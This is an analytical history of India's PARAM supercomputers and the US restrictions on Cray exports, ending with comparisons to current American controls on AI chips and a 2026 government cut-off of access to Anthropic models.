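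Popular accounts often call the PARAM 8000 28 times as powerful as the Cray, but that figure belongs to the later 6-gigaflop machine.

### Zurich, and the size of the finished machine

C-DAC had a 64-node prototype running by mid-1990 and took it to the Zurich conference that September. Its peak speed was 272 megaflops (64 nodes at 4.25 megaflops each), and reaching 5 gigaflops would have taken nearly 1,200 transputers even in theory. The Better India has since written that the PARAM 8000 reached 5 gigaflops in tests and was the second fastest supercomputer in the world, but neither claim can be right.

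Computers faster than the PARAM prototype were already in use. *iPSC/860*, an entry in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers, describes a 64-processor Intel machine installed in 1990. Its measured speed on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large set of equations, was 1.4 gigaflops, five times the prototype's theoretical maximum. The four-processor Cray X-MP at NCAR, a design from the mid-1980s, had more than three times the prototype's peak speed.

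The story probably began with a narrower claim, which could be true, that the PARAM came second to an American machine among those that ran at the show. The conference held a "Computation Race", and Burkhart printed the rules, but the volume went to press before the event and has no results. It is not clear that the PARAM entered. Patnaik claimed only that the scientists in Zurich saw a machine comparable to those built in Europe, which was a considerable achievement after two years.

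Accounts also differ on whether C-DAC delivered 64 or 256 nodes in 1991. The evidence favours 256. Patnaik explicitly gives that number, and Bhandarkar remembered a 256-processor machine. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* rates the 1991 PARAM 8000 at one gigaflop, far more than 64 transputers could have reached. The smaller number probably comes from the prototype, or from the 64-node version that C-DAC planned to hand over to Indian manufacturers.

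Patnaik dates the delivery to August 1991 and Kuvelkar to July. Either date meets C-DAC's three-year deadline if the three years began in August 1988, but not if they began that March, when the organisation took its present name.

### Radar images and the move to Intel

Much of the PARAM's early work came from the space programme, whose scientists could not use the weather Cray. In June 1989 C-DAC and the space agency began a joint project to process satellite radar images. Dasgupta recalled that processing a scene from the European satellite ERS-1 had taken eight hours on an American VAX-11/780 computer with a vector processor attached. Eight PARAM nodes did it in 40 minutes. The agency later based its whole system for processing these images on the PARAM.

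The VAX was a 1970s design, so this speedup doesn't show that the PARAM could match a contemporary supercomputer. The gain also depended heavily on the program. For another of the space agency's image-processing packages, Bhatkar expected four nodes to run only 2.5 times as fast as a VAX. But the agency needed its images sooner, and eight transputers were enough for that.

C-DAC also used 15 nodes to calculate the flow of air past a blunt-nosed cone, about ten times faster than an older mainframe could. Bhatkar wrote that such work would help in designing satellite launchers and re-entry vehicles, the kind of calculation the safeguards barred from the Cray. He did not mention weather forecasting, the original reason for wanting a Cray, among the applications C-DAC was developing. The government had given that job to another Indian parallel computer project.

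In 1992 C-DAC began replacing the transputer as the main processor with Intel's i860, which had a claimed peak of 60 megaflops, about 14 times the transputer's. In the new machine, the PARAM 8600, each i860 did the arithmetic while four transputers handled its messages. C-DAC wanted PARAM 8000 owners to be able to upgrade by swapping the processor boards, and it adapted PARAS so that existing programs would be easy to move to the new machine.

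Sixteen nodes of the PARAM 8600 sustained 100 to 200 megaflops, the same as all 256 nodes of its predecessor. This was 10 to 21 percent of the peak speed Intel claimed, hardly a larger share than the older machine had achieved. But the new machine needed far fewer processors, which now came from an American company.

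## What the restrictions achieved, and what they show about controls on AI chips

Vajiram and Ravi, a company that coaches Indians for the civil service exams, says in its notes that India founded C-DAC "in context of denial of import of Supercomputers by USA". Patnaik, who worked in the field at the time, wrote that the delays in getting the Cray were a major motive for the programme, but so was a "firm belief" that India had the talent to develop the technology itself.

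### Would India have built supercomputers anyway?

In 1986, while officials were still negotiating for the Cray, the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore started up Flosolver, a parallel computer with four Intel processors of the kind found in early personal computers. The laboratory built it because it needed to calculate airflow, its UNIVAC mainframe was too slow, and similar machines were appearing abroad, none of which had to do with US policy.

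Patnaik describes four Indian machines besides the PARAM, including Flosolver. The speeds below are sustained, except for CHIPPS, for which he gives only the target speed.

| Machine | Builder | Date | First purpose | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flosolver | National Aerospace Laboratories | Running in 1986 | Airflow | Over 15 megaflops |
| CHIPPS | C-DOT, a government telecommunications centre | Contract in February 1988 | Weather and radio astronomy | 200 megaflops (target) |
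| PACE | ANURAG, a defence laboratory | Begun in August 1988 | Aircraft design | Over 30 megaflops with 128 processors |
| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | Built in 1992 | Nuclear and related research | Over 160 megaflops with 24 processors |

The Department of Science and Technology commissioned CHIPPS, partly for weather forecasting, three months before it signed the contract to buy the Cray. It may have wanted a fallback in case of more trouble with the Americans. But the government was also paying C-DOT to design Indian telephone exchanges, so its interest in domestic technology extended beyond supercomputers.

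ANUPAM, the computer built at Bhabha, India's main nuclear laboratory, is better evidence that the restrictions mattered. Until 1992 Bhabha's scientists used old Norsk Data computers that took hours to solve moderate problems. They talked to C-DAC about a faster machine and worked out that they needed a sustained 200 megaflops. They then built their own "in view of the vulnerability of this programme", as Patnaik put it, though he did not explain the vulnerability. Martin and Raghuram wrote that Bhabha and ANURAG developed their computers because the United States had blocked the use of the Cray for nuclear and space research. They added that the aerospace laboratory followed suit, but its computer, Flosolver, came first.

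If they are right about Bhabha, the safeguards did more than the refusal of the X-MP/24 to push it into building computers. The safeguards would have barred nuclear scientists from using the weather centre's Cray whichever model the US had approved.

The case of C-DAC is harder to judge. Auerbach wrote that India paid for its own supercomputers because it was tired of licensing battles. He cannot have meant the battle over the Bangalore Cray, because C-DAC had been at work for about two years when Cray built that machine. India founded C-DAC only a month after the agreement on the weather Cray, so planning for the three-year national programme must have started during the negotiations, when India did not know whether it would get a Cray.

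India would probably have built parallel computers anyway, since it was already doing so. The dispute probably increased the scale of the effort by helping to persuade the government to pay for a national project rather than leave the work to individual laboratories.

### Pistols and assault rifles

When India gave up on the second Cray in December 1992, people on both sides of the argument in Washington took C-DAC's success as proof that they had been right.

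Milhollin told Auerbach that the policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own machine. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. The argument is stronger than it may sound, because a control can be useful even if it doesn't stop a country from building a machine, as long as the machine is worse, later and more expensive. And if Washington agreed to sell whatever India could nearly build for itself, every Indian advance would let India buy a better American computer.

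The PARAM was also much harder to use than a Cray, because buyers had to adapt their programs to it before they could do any work. Lokesh Bhasin, who had left C-DAC for Cray's new parent company, Silicon Graphics, told Martin and Raghuram that the difference was "like a product and a prototype". Bhasin had a commercial interest in favoring Cray, but C-DAC's need for more than 20 partner institutions to help convert programs supports his comparison.

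The Cray waiting in Wisconsin was probably slower than the PARAM 8000, in both peak and sustained speed, so Milhollin's comparison of a Cray to an assault rifle doesn't fit it well. The comparison works better for the newest Crays, which Auerbach said were far more powerful than any PARAM.

Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce, who had once worked on export controls for the government, called the affair a "horror story" for both American business and non-proliferation. Lisa Kjaer, who ran international trade affairs at Cray's Washington office, said the government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. An Indian buyer could now get a cheaper computer without spending foreign currency. Kjaer thought the Cray was still the better product, but not by enough to outweigh India's anger at having to give up control over how it was used.

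Kjaer was not neutral, because Cray had just lost a $10 million sale. But the security half of the argument doesn't depend on Cray's profits, because a supplier can impose safeguards only on a computer it sells. India could use a PARAM in its nuclear programme without asking anyone, and Auerbach pointed out that it could also sell one to Iran, Iraq or Libya. By 1998, US energy officials had told GAO that they believed the PARAM could perform at about 2,000 MTOPS, but they had not been able to get access to test it.

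This argument's weakness is its assumption that India would have stopped building its own supercomputers if the United States had sold it more. India already had a Cray in Delhi and kept building them. More sales might have shrunk C-DAC's market, but the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre would still have needed a computer free of American supervision.

### Was the PARAM 28 times as powerful?

Much of the Indian pride in the episode rests on Auerbach's claim that the later 6-gigaflop PARAM was 28 times as fast as the undelivered Cray. The claim holds for peak speed.

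Sustained speed is a fairer test. If the 6-gigaflop machine sustained the same 10 to 21 percent of peak as a 16-node PARAM 8600, it ran at roughly 625 to 1,250 megaflops. That is between 6 and 21 times as fast as a one-processor X-MP, which was estimated earlier at 60 to 100 megaflops. The true figure was probably towards the lower end, because a program usually loses efficiency as it spreads over more nodes.

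Even 6 times would have been an achievement, though the Cray's design was by then 11 years old. Vajiram and Ravi apply the figure to the original PARAM 8000 and the X-MP/24, but the peak speeds of those two machines differ by a factor of only about 2.3.

### Who bought the PARAM, and who went back to Cray

Any competitor Washington created was a small one. Auerbach counted 14 buyers by March 1993, among them universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. In October 1996 Martin and Raghuram put total sales at 30, only four of them abroad. That is fewer foreign sales than Auerbach's list implies, so perhaps some of his buyers never took delivery. Around the same time, Business Standard's *C-Dac Develops Supercomputer* gave a total of 32, including two of the newer PARAM 9000. Auerbach put the price of a PARAM at $350,000. If that was typical, all 32 would have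 brought in about $11 million, little more than the price of the Cray that India never took.

GAO found in 1998 that American manufacturers reported losing no sales in India's tier of countries to foreign competitors. It also concluded that India, China and Russia still built few high-performance computers, and that these were less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones.

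The restrictions had in effect protected C-DAC from its strongest competitor, and C-DAC had more trouble once the United States relaxed them. By 1996 Cray was selling in India again, and Silicon Graphics had hired several of C-DAC's key engineers. Bhatkar complained that the Americans now wanted to keep an Indian industry from developing, and asked why India should open its market when Europe used its own supercomputers. Even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre planned to buy a Cray, according to the head of its computer division, because its own ANUPAM would need to be modified for some high-speed jobs. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that laboratories with Crays would neglect their own machines, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

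Cray and C-DAC competed directly to replace the weather centre's X-MP. In January 1997 Ahmed reported that Cray had offered its latest models, such as the T-90, while C-DAC had offered a version of the PARAM 9000 said to be twice as good as the X-MP at running the centre's forecasting program. That was a small improvement over a computer that had been in Delhi for nearly eight years. Maintaining the X-MP cost the centre 25 million rupees a year, and Cray said a new machine would cost slightly less than two years of that maintenance.

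There was already a dispute about how well the PARAM ran the forecasting program. Bhasin, who had helped adapt the program while at C-DAC, said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Bhatkar replied that the program was written for a Cray and that the PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. It is unclear what the government decided in 1997, but the next Cray listed in the centre's own history dates from 2001.

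Later the weather centre bought from IBM, then Cray again, then the French company Bull, according to its entry in the TOP500 ranking. *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* (Feldman, 2018) describes the return to Cray, in which India paid $67 million for two machines and related services. The one at NCMRWF had a peak of 2.8 petaflops, or 2.8 million billion operations a second, about 12 million times the peak of the X-MP/14. The other went to a meteorological institute in Pune, C-DAC's home city, and had a peak of 4 petaflops, which made it the fastest computer in India.

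Three decades after India set out to build an alternative to imported supercomputers, its forecasters still preferred to import. This does not necessarily mean that Indian engineering had failed, because Britain's weather service used the same Cray model and more than three-quarters of the main centres for long-range forecasting had chosen Cray.

### What faster computers could add to a bomb

The restrictions were meant to guard against weapons work, and the best evidence on this is an Energy Department study of June 1998, which GAO summarised. It found that the value of a fast computer to a weapons programme depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on having good test data. A new nuclear state would probably build simple designs, for which a personal computer is enough. India exploded its first device in 1974, two years before Cray delivered its first supercomputer, so computer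 controls could at most have slowed India's move to more advanced designs.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 provided the data it had lacked. The PARAM, at an estimated 2,000 MTOPS, fell within the range of computers that India might now use more effectively, according to the study. India could already build a fast computer itself when it obtained the data that made one more valuable for weapons work.

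That does not show how much the restrictions slowed Indian weapons designers before 1998, and nobody seems to have published what they calculated or on which machines. American officials knew even less about other weapons, and could not tell GAO how particular countries would use such computers to develop missiles or conventional arms. The Commerce Department argued that computing power was secondary for many military uses, but the Pentagon disagreed.

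### Whole machines and single chips

*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami's February 2026 study for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, compares the supercomputer restrictions with today's American controls on AI chips. Goswami sorts past controls by how much of the supply chain the restricting country controlled and how well other suppliers cooperated. He places the supercomputer restrictions in the "Fragile Bloc", his term for strong control and weak cooperation. He argues that American companies dominated the market, but the restrictions were mostly unilateral, so India could develop its own machines and find other partners.

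The history only partly fits this. Goswami dates the restrictions to India's 1998 nuclear tests, more than a decade after the argument over the weather Cray began. Since 1984, the United States had also coordinated its controls with Japan, at first the only other country selling supercomputers, so cooperation on complete supercomputers was about as good as it could be.

The restrictions left a gap in components. C-DAC designed a computer around the Inmos transputer, a British processor that anyone could buy, and later around an American processor. *High-Performance Computing*, an American and Russian study from the early 1990s by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, explains why governments could do little about this. Inmos had made over a million transputers and was selling about 250,000 a year, and its main distributor had an office in India. Hundreds of the chips would fit in a suitcase. The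 links that joined them into a parallel computer were built into each chip, so a seller could not easily disable them. The study describes the advanced software for running hundreds of processors together as easier to control, but C-DAC's engineers wrote their own.

The AI chip controls apply to the processors themselves. A country that cannot buy them must make them or use weaker ones. Making them requires extremely precise manufacturing equipment, and Goswami points out that the most advanced type comes mainly from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict what China can buy, and C-DAC never faced comparable restrictions. Its method of joining many weaker processors is still possible, but using more processors requires more communication between them, more electricity and more programming.

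Goswami nevertheless expects the controls on China to fail eventually. He forecasts three to five years of serious difficulty, then Chinese chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030 and near parity within a decade. He thinks AI software will be even harder to control because algorithms spread more easily than machines. His main precedents are India's nuclear and space programmes, in which India eventually mastered the restricted technology. Supercomputing is a weaker precedent, because C-DAC never had to learn to make advanced processors and Goswami himself says that India still has a long way to go in the field.

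China has already advanced further in supercomputing than India ever did. A Chinese machine, LineShine, is again first in the TOP500 list of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It reached 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations a second, on the standard Linpack test. It also came first, with 22 petaflops, on a second test that depends more on moving data. That is only 1 percent of its Linpack speed, so the old gap between arithmetic speed and performance on useful work remains.

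American controls have therefore not stopped China from building the world's fastest ranked scientific computer. They may still be holding back its AI industry, since the ranking is based on Linpack, which uses high-precision arithmetic, and AI training mostly does not. Xinhua counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the list, though the list includes only machines whose owners submit results.

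C-DAC still builds computers around imported processors. Its fastest machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list, PARAM Rudra-104, uses processors from Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies. It ranked 245th with a score of 7 petaflops, about one three-hundredth of LineShine's.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

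The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was too narrow to justify a recall. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report by researchers at Amazon.

India waited years for permission to receive a Cray, but once the machine was in Delhi, Washington could not switch it off remotely. In June 2026, by contrast, customers lost a service they were already using, without warning. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, raised this "kill switch" with American officials in Washington later that month. He said they had assured India that they would not cut off access once they had provided it (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'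 as 'Pax Silica' expands*). Krishnan also said the Americans were considering a review of models before release, which would put the main decision before delivery again, as it was with the Cray.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had by then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Foreign users got Fable 5 back, but Anthropic still had to work out with the government when its international partners could have Mythos 5.

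India's first response resembled its response in 1987. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar), citing The Economic Times, reported within three days of the order that the government was planning AI infrastructure under Indian control. The government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in its AI strategy, and wanted more data centres in India. Local data centres would help against another order like June's only if they ran models that India itself held, because access to a model on an American company's servers can still end overnight.

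They would also need chips. India's national AI programme, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, had assembled about 38,000 graphics processors by late 2025, nearly four times its original target. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) criticises most of the government's recent papers on AI for treating computing power as something to buy rather than make. Such purchases depend on American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced AI chips. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

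Bhandari thinks India has done better with its separate semiconductor programme, which has attracted foreign manufacturers and a large chip factory, now under construction at Dholera in Gujarat. The factory's owners have signed a memorandum with ASML and want to use its equipment, so even chips made in India would depend on a supplier whose exports to China are already restricted.
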